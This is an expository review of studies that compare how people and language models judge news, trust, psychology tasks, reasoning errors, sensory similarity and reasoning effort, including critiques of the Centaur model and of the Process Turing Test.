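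Loru and colleagues conclude that people and models evaluate news by fundamentally different mechanisms. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it includes no comparison in which a person and a model gave matching answers and both of their processes were recorded. The models' answers matched those of NewsGuard's experts, whose steps nobody recorded. Lay participants did follow a recorded procedure, but their answers didn't match the experts' or, for reliable sites, the AI agents'.

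The difference over ownership may also reflect expertise. Professional fact-checkers often leave a site to find out who is behind it, and most other people don't. On this criterion the agents resembled professionals more than the participants did, and professionals following the same procedure might have differed from the participants in the same way. If so, the gap between models and trained people is probably smaller, though there may still be one.

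The rankings also don't show what the judges did afterwards. Someone can rank accuracy first and then be swayed by spelling mistakes. The researchers attribute the shared first choice to comprehension and deliberate reasoning in people and to word associations in models, but they didn't measure any of these processes. The 1-to-5 scores could provide a better test, because a lens-model analysis could estimate which scores best predicted each judge's verdicts. However, with six sites per participant, the analysis would have to pool data from many people.

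The procedure also limits the comparison. People and agents both chose criteria, read articles and then gave a verdict, but the researchers fixed that order, so it is no evidence that either group would follow it on their own. Within those steps, a participant could let a suspicious article affect every score, whereas the five scoring agents worked independently.

### How much each quality counts

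In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) estimated how much weight people and models give to different traits when judging someone, instead of asking them. They presented five models and about 1,000 people with descriptions of a manager, a friend who wanted a business loan, a friend starting a charity, a trip guide or a babysitter. The descriptions varied the person's competence, benevolence, integrity, age, gender and religion. The participants and models then made a decision, such as how much to lend or how many hours to leave a child with the babysitter. The models came from OpenAI and Google, included GPT-5 and several versions of Gemini, and produced 43,200 runs.

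In most scenarios, both people and models placed more trust in someone competent and honest. But people's ratings of competence, benevolence and integrity tended to rise and fall together, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect. In the manager scenario, the correlation between benevolence and integrity ratings was 0.72 for people and 0.34 for GPT-5. This difference between people and models didn't appear for every model in every scenario. For babysitters, the correlation between competence and integrity ratings was 0.80 for GPT-4o mini, about the same as the 0.78 for people.

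The models' decisions were also easier to predict. A linear formula based on the three qualities and the demographic details explained 84% of the variation in GPT-5's babysitting decisions but only 21% of the variation in people's. For donations, it explained about 15% of GPT-5's variation and almost none of people's. Lerman and Dover describe the models as behaving more like fixed functions of the text, while people vary and respond to context.

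A simpler explanation for much of this gap is that people have different personal standards. Every run of GPT-5 comes from the same model, but the roughly 200 human answers in each scenario came from different people, who judged one description each. Even if each person followed a perfectly consistent rule, their pooled answers would look noisy if some considered $50 a generous donation and others $5,000. The manager scenario fits this explanation. There the judges rated trust on a five-point scale, which leaves less room for personal standards, and the formula explained 62% of the variation in people's answers and 73% in GPT-5's. To compare consistency, researchers would need many judgments from each person.

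The halo effect is harder to explain this way, though differences in how generously people use a rating scale could produce some of it. The study also found that most models recommended larger loans to men, by about $5,400 in GPT-5's case. The human estimate was in the opposite direction but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Thirty short tasks

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, came closest to recording the steps themselves. Their Process Turing Test compares how people and machines do a task instead of what they write in a conversation. They gave 30 tasks, mostly well-known ones from psychology, to 100 people and kept the data from 97. They also collected 50 runs from each of three 2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each task had at most ten trials and took less than a minute.

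In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The score is the amount won. Measures of the player's process include how often they return to a deck after a win, how often they leave it after a loss, and how widely they explore at the start. Two players could win the same amount even if one leaves a deck after every loss and the other works through the decks in a fixed order.

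The researchers also included two CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People and agents solved these about equally well but clicked the tiles in different patterns.

Overall, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier to tell people from agents, once using the process measures and once using only the score. They reported the results as the *area under the curve*, or AUC. If the classifier gives each run a number $s$ for how human it looks, then

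$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{person}} > s_{\text{agent}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{person}} = s_{\text{agent}})$$

for a randomly chosen person and a randomly chosen agent. Suppose three people get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two agents get 0.6 and 0.2. The person has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

On the 13 tasks where people and agents had matching scores, the process measures distinguished the two groups with an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.55 for the scores. The low AUC for the scores was almost inevitable, because the researchers chose these tasks using the Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the same comparison of pairs as the AUC. A task on which scores separated people from agents would not have counted as matched. On the other 17 tasks, the gap was much smaller, at 0.87 for the process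 measures and 0.80 for the scores. The process classifiers also usually used several numbers, while the score classifiers used one.

The 0.88 still shows that on tasks where agents and people did equally well overall, something else about their behaviour usually distinguished them. The "process measures" that capture these differences vary by task. Some record the order of actions, as in the CAPTCHAs, while others are just more detailed scores. For a task about continuing a sequence, they are the accuracy at each of five difficulty levels and the slope across the levels. If people got 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, and agents got 70% of both, their average scores would match but these measures would differ. This would be good evidence that different things make the task hard for people and agents, but it wouldn't reveal any of the steps that either took.

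### Screenshots and missing instructions

The agents' interface could have produced some of the differences. Before each action, an agent received a screenshot and returned a short command, such as a pair of coordinates, which other software turned into a click or a key press. People watched a continuous display and used a mouse. In a pointing task, the distance between click and target partly reflects how precisely a person can move their hand, while for an agent it reflects the coordinates in its command. Rmus and colleagues acknowledge that the screenshots probably explain why the agents scored badly on several tasks with moving images, but screenshots can also affect process measures when agents and people score the same.

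In a test of visual memory, people saw coloured squares flash up and disappear, then clicked where one had been. The agents' prompt refers to two images, one showing the squares and one showing the empty screen. An agent with access to both could find the square in the first image while answering, so it would not have to rely on memory as people did.

The instructions differed as well. In the Information Sampling Task, players turn over numbered tiles before deciding which of two rows has the higher values. People were told that they would lose points for each tile they turned over. The agents' prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention losing points. If an agent turned over more tiles than people did, it could be responding sensibly to its prompt, and a person with the same prompt might do the same. For choices between money now and money later, people were told that there were no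 right answers, while agents were told to "reason about the tradeoff".

These problems matter a great deal for claims about cognitive processes, but less for a website that wants to block bots, because a difference caused by screenshots is just as useful for telling bots from people. A fairer experiment would give people the same screenshots and instructions as the models and have them type their commands.

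Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, which presumably has a commercial interest in telling people from machines, so an independent replication would be useful. The fourth, Thomas Griffiths, is at Princeton University. He and Milena Rmus helped develop a model that imitates people, which the study uses as a comparison.

### A model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced the model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In one experiment, people learned which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens. The text gives the instructions, then describes each tree, the key the participant pressed and the points they won or missed.

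The researchers then *fine-tuned* Llama 3.1 70B on these texts, meaning they continued its training on a narrower set of data. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They trained only the new weights, adjusting them to raise the probability the model assigned to the choices people had made.

Centaur predicts the next choice from the instructions and everything that has happened in the session so far. The researchers measured its accuracy by the average negative log-likelihood,

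$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(c_i \mid \text{instructions and earlier trials})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice $c_i$ that the person made. Lower is better. On participants whose data it had not trained on, Centaur averaged 0.44. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and specialized models from cognitive science averaged 0.56. In more familiar terms, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models. It beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments that the researchers compared.

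Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. One was a version of a familiar learning task with flying carpets in place of spaceships, where Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialized model 0.61 (lower is better). Another added a third option to a gambling task that had only two in the training data. Centaur scored 0.42, while the specialized model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 of random guessing. On logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Random guessing would score 1.61 if the questions had their usual five options, so Centaur may have predicted people's answers better than Llama did without predicting them well.

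The researchers also ran Centaur by itself on a few experiments, feeding its own choices back into the text. In one gambling task it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, and the player may win a reward in either. Some people repeat a first choice that was followed by a reward. Others consider whether that choice led to its usual situation before the reward came, and many mix the two strategies. Repeated runs of Centaur produced a similar spread of strategies. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that this task has no fixed set of correct answers and is meant to identify how people learn and decide. Reproducing the human spread is therefore better evidence about process than a matching score would be, though that evidence still comes from the pattern of choices.

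In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist outside the project, calls Centaur the first model that can do all these kinds of task "just like a human subject".

### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur predicts people because it follows the task as they do, it should do much worse when the text no longer describes the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the descriptions of each trial, and in another they replaced the instructions with one to choose the letter J every time. In the most extreme condition they deleted everything except the list of keys the participant had pressed.

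Centaur predicted people best with the original text, but it still beat the specialized models on all four tasks with no instructions or with the misleading instruction. With only the list of key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

The three conditions don't support this equally well. Deleting the instructions leaves a lot of information about the task. In the garden experiment, for example, the text still describes every tree and how many points the participant would have won by planting it, and a psychologist could probably work out the rest. The result for the order to choose J is also hard to interpret, because the text then shows the participant pressing other keys too, and a good forecaster would soon conclude that this person wasn't obeying the order. Ignoring it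 is a mistake only if Centaur is supposed to act as a person who has just received it. Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate people as well as predict them, so the result does count against the claim about simulation.

The bare list of key presses is the most damaging condition, because it contains no information about what the choices were about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to *sequential dependencies*, meaning that people's earlier choices partly predict their later ones. In their tests, Centaur beat specialized models even when the text contained no task, but did worse than them on other tasks when the choice history was missing.

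A small calculation shows how far such a shortcut can go. Suppose a player with two options repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that knows only this has an average negative log-likelihood of

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

which is better than the specialized models' average of 0.56 across Centaur's experiments, although the program has no information about rewards, trees or gardens. A tendency to repeat oneself is a real feature of human behaviour, and a good model should include it. But people repeat choices for different reasons, such as habit, satisfaction with the last result or lack of interest, and a program can exploit the repetition without sharing any of them.

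Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues tested whether the AI model Centaur would behave in ways no person could. According to O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give a reaction time of one millisecond. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they argue that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and that its developers never tested it severely.

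The digit result is hard to reconcile with a shared process for short-term memory. A language model can reread the whole list each time it produces a digit, while a person has to hold the list in mind. The reaction-time result is weaker evidence, because Centaur was printing a number, not reacting to anything. Binz and colleagues found that people respond more slowly when Centaur's predictions are less certain, so its outputs contain some information about human timing. This is compatible with Bowers's result, because a model can learn which choices people find difficult without having any process that takes longer on those choices.

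### Does prediction explain anything?

Bowers and colleagues also object that even a perfect imitation of human choices wouldn't explain those choices. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. He notes that its developers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition and moderated this claim when their paper appeared in *Nature*.

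According to the published paper, a model that predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step towards a unified theory, which the paper leaves to future research. The paper also gives an example of how prediction might help. In an experiment on consumer choice, people compared two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more trustworthy than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties.

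This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies considered in the original study, but not nearly as well as Centaur did. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower scores are better and extra adjustable parameters carry a penalty, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was favoured by a better expert. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the score fell to 71.7.

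The new formula is an explicit hypothesis that other psychologists can test, and Centaur helped find it by showing which choices were predictable. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Binz and colleagues have since developed this approach by repeatedly refining a readable model of a task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. This partly answers the objection about explanation, but it doesn't show that Centaur weighs expert ratings as people do, because the method works as long as Centaur's predictions are accurate.

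Musslick (2025) defends simulators on the same grounds. He compares them to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how proteins fold inside a cell. Researchers can use a good simulator to choose between experimental designs before recruiting participants. The comparison supports using Centaur as a tool, but it also implies that a model can predict an outcome accurately without reproducing the process behind it.

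### Training a model to take human steps

Rmus and colleagues asked whether training could also make a model's process measures look human. They used three tasks that they could present as text: the Iowa Gambling Task, the tile-turning task and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. They compared Centaur with the three models from the main study and with two kinds of fine-tuned model, in five sizes from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

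The first kind of training taught a model to predict each action that people took in a task. The second kind added a penalty for process measures that differed from the human average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{actions}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the model's value for process measure $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation among people. $\lambda$ and $w_k$ control how much the penalty counts. One measure in the gambling task is the tendency to choose the same deck twice in a row. Suppose the model last chose deck C and gives it a probability of 0.3 on the next turn. If this probability also averages 0.3 over the whole run, while people's average is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the measure adds $(-0.2/0.2)^2 = 1$ to the sum before weighting. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make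 repetition more likely.

The researchers measured how far each model was from people with Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, and averaged its absolute value over the process measures. They also trained a classifier to distinguish people from models that lacked this special training, and counted how many runs it classified as human.

| Model | Distance from people | Runs classified as human |
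|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Trained on actions | 0.40 | 42% |
| Trained on process measures | 0.22 | 66% |
| Trained on actions, tested on a new task | 0.62 | 17% |
| Trained on process measures, tested on a new task | 0.66 | 20% |

The figures for the specially trained models are averages over the five sizes. The other models' results varied widely between tasks, so a single average is a poor guide to how human a model's processes are. Claude was very unlike people in the gambling task, with a distance of 3.32, but fairly close to them in card sorting, at 0.48, where Centaur's distance was 0.76. GPT-5's distance from people was 0.27 in the task of turning over tiles.

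Training a model on people's choices seems to bring its process measures closer to theirs. The classifier accepted 44% of Centaur's runs, but 18% of those from a similar Llama model without such training. Adding the penalty brought the measures closer still, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, matched best, with an average distance of 0.06. The researchers had trained it to match these measures, so the result doesn't show that it thinks more like a person than GPT-5 does.

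The classifier and the distance measure can disagree. Among the models trained on process measures, the largest passed as human in 90.5% of its runs, more than any other, but its distance from people was also the greatest of the five, at 0.40. The classifier had learned to recognize how ordinary models differ from people, so a specially trained model could avoid those differences and still differ in ways the classifier had not been trained to detect.

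Process measures are therefore open to the same objection as answers. Clicks and switches between decks are more detailed outputs, and a model can learn to produce them from records of human behaviour. Once a model has trained on a measure, matching people on it is hardly any evidence of a shared process. Centaur's training also weakens this evidence, though to a lesser degree, because a model that learns to predict each choice will also reproduce many patterns in those choices.

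Researchers can try to avoid this problem by testing measures that the training left out. When Rmus and colleagues tested such measures within the same task, the classifier accepted 39% of runs from the models trained on process measures and 34% from those trained on actions. On a different task, both figures fell to 20% or less. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had matched particular measures without acquiring a more general human approach.

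That is plausible, but the test is harder than it looks because measures from different tasks mostly had low correlations with one another. How someone plays the gambling task reveals little about how they will turn over tiles. A model trained on the gambling task therefore had little information about how people behave on the tile task, even if it had learned the gambling task in a very human way. A fairer test would use a new task that depends on the same ability, such as a second gambling game with different decks and rewards. It should also be a task for which psychologists can predict what people will do from the process they are thought to use.

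## Experiments that compare errors, sensory ratings and effort

If two pupils add 47 and 38 and both get 85, they could have used any sound method, but if both get 75, they probably both forgot to carry the 1. A rare shared error is stronger evidence of a shared process than a shared correct answer, because pupils who work differently are unlikely to make the same mistake.

A shared error can come from the difficulty of the question as well as from copying. For example, a blurred photograph is hard to recognise by any method.

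### Counting shared errors

Two good systems agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency* that allows for this. It records each answer only as right or wrong and counts how often the two systems are both right or both wrong. It then compares that observed agreement, $c_{obs}$, with the agreement $c_{exp}$ that we would expect if their errors were unrelated:

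$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. A $\kappa$ of 1 means the systems succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

Suppose each system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

| | If errors are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
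| Only the first right | 16 | 8 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Total agreement | 68 | 84 |

The expected agreement is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.5$$

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret this number in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two systems are equally accurate, $\kappa$ is the share of results that the second would have to copy from the first to produce the same agreement, if it answered the remaining questions independently. In the example, copying 50 results gives 50 agreements, and answering the other 50 questions independently gives $0.68 \times 50 = 34$ more, for a total of 84.

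This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. If a person is right 71% of the time and a model 90% of the time, they must disagree on at least 19 questions in 100. Their $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.43, even if the person misses every question the model misses. A perfect model has a $\kappa$ of 0 with anyone who makes a mistake. Klein and colleagues therefore warn that a model can look less human just because it is more accurate, and they recommend using questions that people get right about half the time.

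Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image classifiers, which are neural networks that name the object in a picture. In one test, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.33. The value was 0.07 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50, and 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. The researchers concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies. Klein and colleagues later reanalysed a larger set of results. They confirmed the gap between people and networks but found that many of the differences between networks could be due to chance. For newer vision models, *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45.

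Two systems with the same strategy can make inconsistent errors if the errors are random slips. Two pupils who both carry correctly but occasionally misread a digit share a method, yet their $\kappa$ will be close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues also hold that systems with the same strategy must make consistent errors, which is too strong in such cases. To interpret a low $\kappa$, we need to know how reliably each system repeats its own errors.

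### The same question, a different mistake

Error consistency does not depend on what the wrong answers were. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on recalling lists of digits. In one setup meant to approximate human memory limits, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often reproduced a whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people rarely do. If a person and a model both failed on a list, their failures would count as a match in $\kappa$ even though they had forgotten different things.

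A more detailed method looks for a rule that would produce each wrong answer. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, applied this method to ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those that Beger and colleagues used. For each puzzle, they started with a short program that solves it. They showed a language model the program and one wrong answer, asked it to propose changes to a few lines, and ran every altered program. They kept only the programs that reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

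In one puzzle, the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern fits the surrounding cells. Some people's answers match those of a program that always flips the pattern the same way. That program skips the search, so it doesn't need fourteen lines of the original program.

The method reproduced about half of the wrong answers considered, both from people and from recent open models that write out their reasoning. On puzzles with solutions written by people, the programs for human errors were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. When the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, it shortened the programs by only 5%, so the procedure itself explains little of the difference. About 23% of the reproduced human errors fitted at least one of the examples the person had seen. The models' errors had the same general features as the human ones, with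 rules that were too simple, explained only some of the examples, or linked the wrong properties of the objects. How much a model simplified depended on how much reasoning it did.

LeGris and colleagues compare this to *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Their programs describe the rule that someone may have applied but, as they acknowledge, not how the person arrived at it. Even the rule is uncertain, because two different programs typically reproduced each human error. Still, the programs are more specific evidence than a count of shared failures, and they suggest that people and models often oversimplify in similar ways.

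### Believable conclusions

A *content effect* is a change in reasoning accuracy caused by changing what a problem is about but not its logical form. For example, this argument is invalid: all students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. The people who write essays might all be non-students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" leaves the argument equally invalid but makes people much less likely to accept it. In an earlier study of such arguments, called syllogisms, people accepted invalid ones with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

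Another example is Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Someone testing the rule should turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 can break it. Most people choose the D, but many choose the 3 instead of the 7. They do much better when the cards stand for people in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Then they readily check the person with a beer and the 16-year-old.

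In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested people and models on newly written syllogisms and Wason problems. The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all long since surpassed by newer models. People and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. On the Wason task, realistic rules clearly helped people and three of the models, but the evidence was weaker for the other two. In a much easier task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", neither people nor models were significantly less accurate when the right answer was absurd.

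Even among syllogisms of the same type, those that people found harder tended to be harder for the models too. This counts against the idea that either group simply applied a rule of logic that ignores content. But several procedures could produce the same effect. One reader might judge only whether the conclusion sounds true, while another might search for a counterexample and give up sooner when the conclusion seems obvious. Both would accept the argument about essays too readily.

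### Chicago, a painting and a pot of stew

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for content effects in everyday situations. One of their questions reads: "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." The options are "North of" and "South of", and the first is correct because turning around doesn't move Chicago. Another question is identical except that a painting replaces Chicago. The study used 433 questions in 11 categories. Some asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause, such as what Ali bumped if a glass broke.

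The main results come from 142 people, who each answered 55 questions in January 2025, and 46 models, ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to GPT-5.2 (2025) and Google's Gemma 4 family. People answered 71% of all questions correctly, including 64% of compass questions about distant places and 58% of those about nearby things. The researchers suggest that a distant place such as Chicago brings to mind a landscape with fixed compass directions, while a nearby thing such as a painting brings to mind a room.

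That explanation doesn't fit all the results. If it were complete, people should do better with nearby objects on questions about what is in front of or behind Ali. But in the main test, they did better with distant objects on those questions too, scoring 75% compared with 67% for nearby ones.

Other changes to the content had far larger effects. In a follow-up set, something is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the thing on the table gets warmer or colder. When the item was coffee, 79% of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

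To measure the models' preferences, Studdiford and Lupyan used *logits*, the raw scores that a network assigns to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. They subtracted the logit of the wrong answer from that of the right one, so a positive difference means that the model scored the right answer higher. Of the models, gemma-4-12b, which has 12 billion weights, best fitted human answers. They averaged the results for each category and each type of question, and across the resulting 22 pairs of averages, the correlation between people and the model was 0.89.

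This high correlation means that people and the model did worse on the same kinds of question, but their answers still differed. On compass questions about nearby things, people were right more often than not, while the model's average logit difference was −7.3. On a single question, that difference would mean odds of about $e^{7.3} \approx 1{,}500$ to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Averaging also hides differences between questions. Across the 96 follow-up questions, the correlation with gemma-4-12b was only 0.40.

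The human errors might have been lapses of attention. To check, the researchers gave the test to a second group and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another. People's accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and those who got a question wrong the first time were about 3.8 times as likely to get it wrong again. This comparison is unclear, because if the researchers repeated only questions that people had got wrong, they would have no initially correct answers to compare them with. Still, people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers, which makes it hard to dismiss all the errors as guesses.

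The researchers also considered whether some participants were secretly using chatbots, which would make human answers look more like a model's. They found no separate cluster of participants whose answers were unusually close to a model's.

### Disturbing parts of the models

Two very different mechanisms could produce these answers. A model might represent "north of" in the same way for every object but sometimes apply it badly, or it might respond to the whole combination of painting, north and turning around. Studdiford and Lupyan tried to distinguish between them by interfering with the models' *attention heads*, the units in each layer that carry out self-attention. The paper often calls them neurons, although a head is a larger component.

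The researchers wrote six variants of each question. Three changed the structure so that the right answer changed, for example by making the painting south of Ali. Three changed only the content, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. They ran the model on a variant, recorded the output of one head, and inserted it into that head while the model processed the original question. This is called *patching*. If $h$ is the head's normal output and $h'$ its output for the variant, the effect is

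$$\Delta = LD(\text{question}) - LD(\text{question} \mid h \leftarrow h')$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose the difference is normally 4. If patching in the mountain version reduces it to 1 but patching in the "south" version reduces it only to 3.5, the head has a content score of 3 and a structure score of 0.5. It is sensitive mainly to content. The researchers averaged such scores over all the questions and ranked the heads. For practical reasons they estimated many of the effects with a faster approximation, which agreed well with direct interference.

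The researchers found both kinds of head and used their outputs to predict how many people would answer each question correctly, testing each prediction on a question they had left out. Content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than structure-sensitive heads did.

The main experiment switched off growing numbers of heads by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the correlation between gemma-4-12b and people. Averaged over the different numbers of heads, the correlation was about 0.20 lower than after switching off structure-sensitive heads. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced the correlation about as little as switching off heads at random. Across 15 models, the difference between content-sensitive and structure-sensitive heads was about 0.14. The follow-up questions, in which only the object changed, gave the same pattern.

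This is stronger evidence than a correlation between answers, because the researchers changed the mechanism and observed the effect. But the design partly favours the result, because within a category such as compass questions, some questions are harder for people than others mostly because of their content. A model can reproduce those differences only by using parts that respond to content.

General damage may also explain some of the drop in similarity to people. Across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads reduced accuracy as well as similarity. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, so switching them off can disrupt the later layers. According to the paper, the random heads came from anywhere in the model. A better control would use random heads from the same layers as the content-sensitive ones.

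### Do people and models both match patterns?

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday causal reasoning in people and models relies heavily on pattern matching, in which the whole situation, including its irrelevant details, prompts the response. They don't deny that either can represent abstract causes, and they note that people can step back and recognise their mistakes about the painting. Their main objection is that critics often treat a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that it doesn't really reason, even though people show the same sensitivity.

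That argument holds whatever the mechanism is. The claim that people and models share a mechanism is less secure, because the researchers intervened only on models. For people, they have only answers, retests and justifications. The inference from models to people therefore still depends on similar outputs, although these are now more detailed and include errors.

The stew answers could also come from a detailed causal model of kitchens. People usually heat stew on a stove, and a storyteller who mentions turning on the stove probably has a reason. Someone with such a model might therefore assume that the stew is about to go on the stove, or that the writer was careless. Coffee is less likely to prompt this assumption. The instructions also asked for the "most likely" completion, which may have encouraged people and models to continue a typical story. Sensitivity to content therefore doesn't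 rule out a causal model, because a good causal model of everyday life contains a lot of content. The compass questions are better evidence, since no ordinary assumption about paintings would lead someone to conclude that one moves from north to south when Ali turns around.

More accurate models also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87%, compared with 71% for the average person and 61% for gemma-4-12b. Some loss of similarity is unavoidable, because a model that avoids human mistakes can't share them. Such a model could be using a human procedure more carefully, as a person with more time might, or it could be using a different procedure. The answers alone don't show which, and the researchers didn't inspect the internal workings of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2.

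### Colours and tastes in words

Some judgments, such as how similar orange is to red, have no right answer. They offer another test, because people base them on sight, hearing or taste, and a model trained only on text has none of these senses.

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds were. The models received written descriptions, such as a colour's numerical code. Their ratings correlated with people's in all six areas, though more closely in some than in others.

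The models' ratings also reproduced two well-known patterns in human ratings. When colours that people rate as similar are placed close together, they form a circle, with purple joining blue back to red. Pitches form a spiral, because a note sounds similar both to its neighbours and to the same note an octave higher. GPT-4, whose training included images, had no clear advantage specific to colour.

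People and models must differ in the early steps here, since nobody showed the models a colour or played them a note. They may share a set of relations, such as orange lying between red and yellow. People write about these relations so often that a network can learn them from text. This is a fairly clear case of outputs matching without a shared perceptual process.

Text seems to carry less information about the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings concerned properties such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others concerned how strongly people experience something through each sense, or through actions of body parts such as the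 hands, mouth and legs.

The models matched people best on properties that involve neither the senses nor movement, less well on sensory properties, and least well on those related to movement. Models whose training included images were closer to people on visual features, which suggests that some of the gap comes from missing information. These results are compatible with those of Marjieh and colleagues, because a model can learn that two colours are similar without learning how much a person uses their hands when dealing with a flower. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so neither shows how well current models would do.

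### Response times and written reasoning

People take longer over harder problems. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, also write more on some problems than on others. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared how long people took on seven kinds of reasoning problem with the number of tokens in the models' written reasoning.

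Within each kind of problem, the models tended to write more on the items that took people longer. The kinds of problem also ranked in a similar order for people and models, with arithmetic among those that took the least effort and ARC puzzles taking the most. The developers had trained these models to reach correct answers, not to imitate how long people take.

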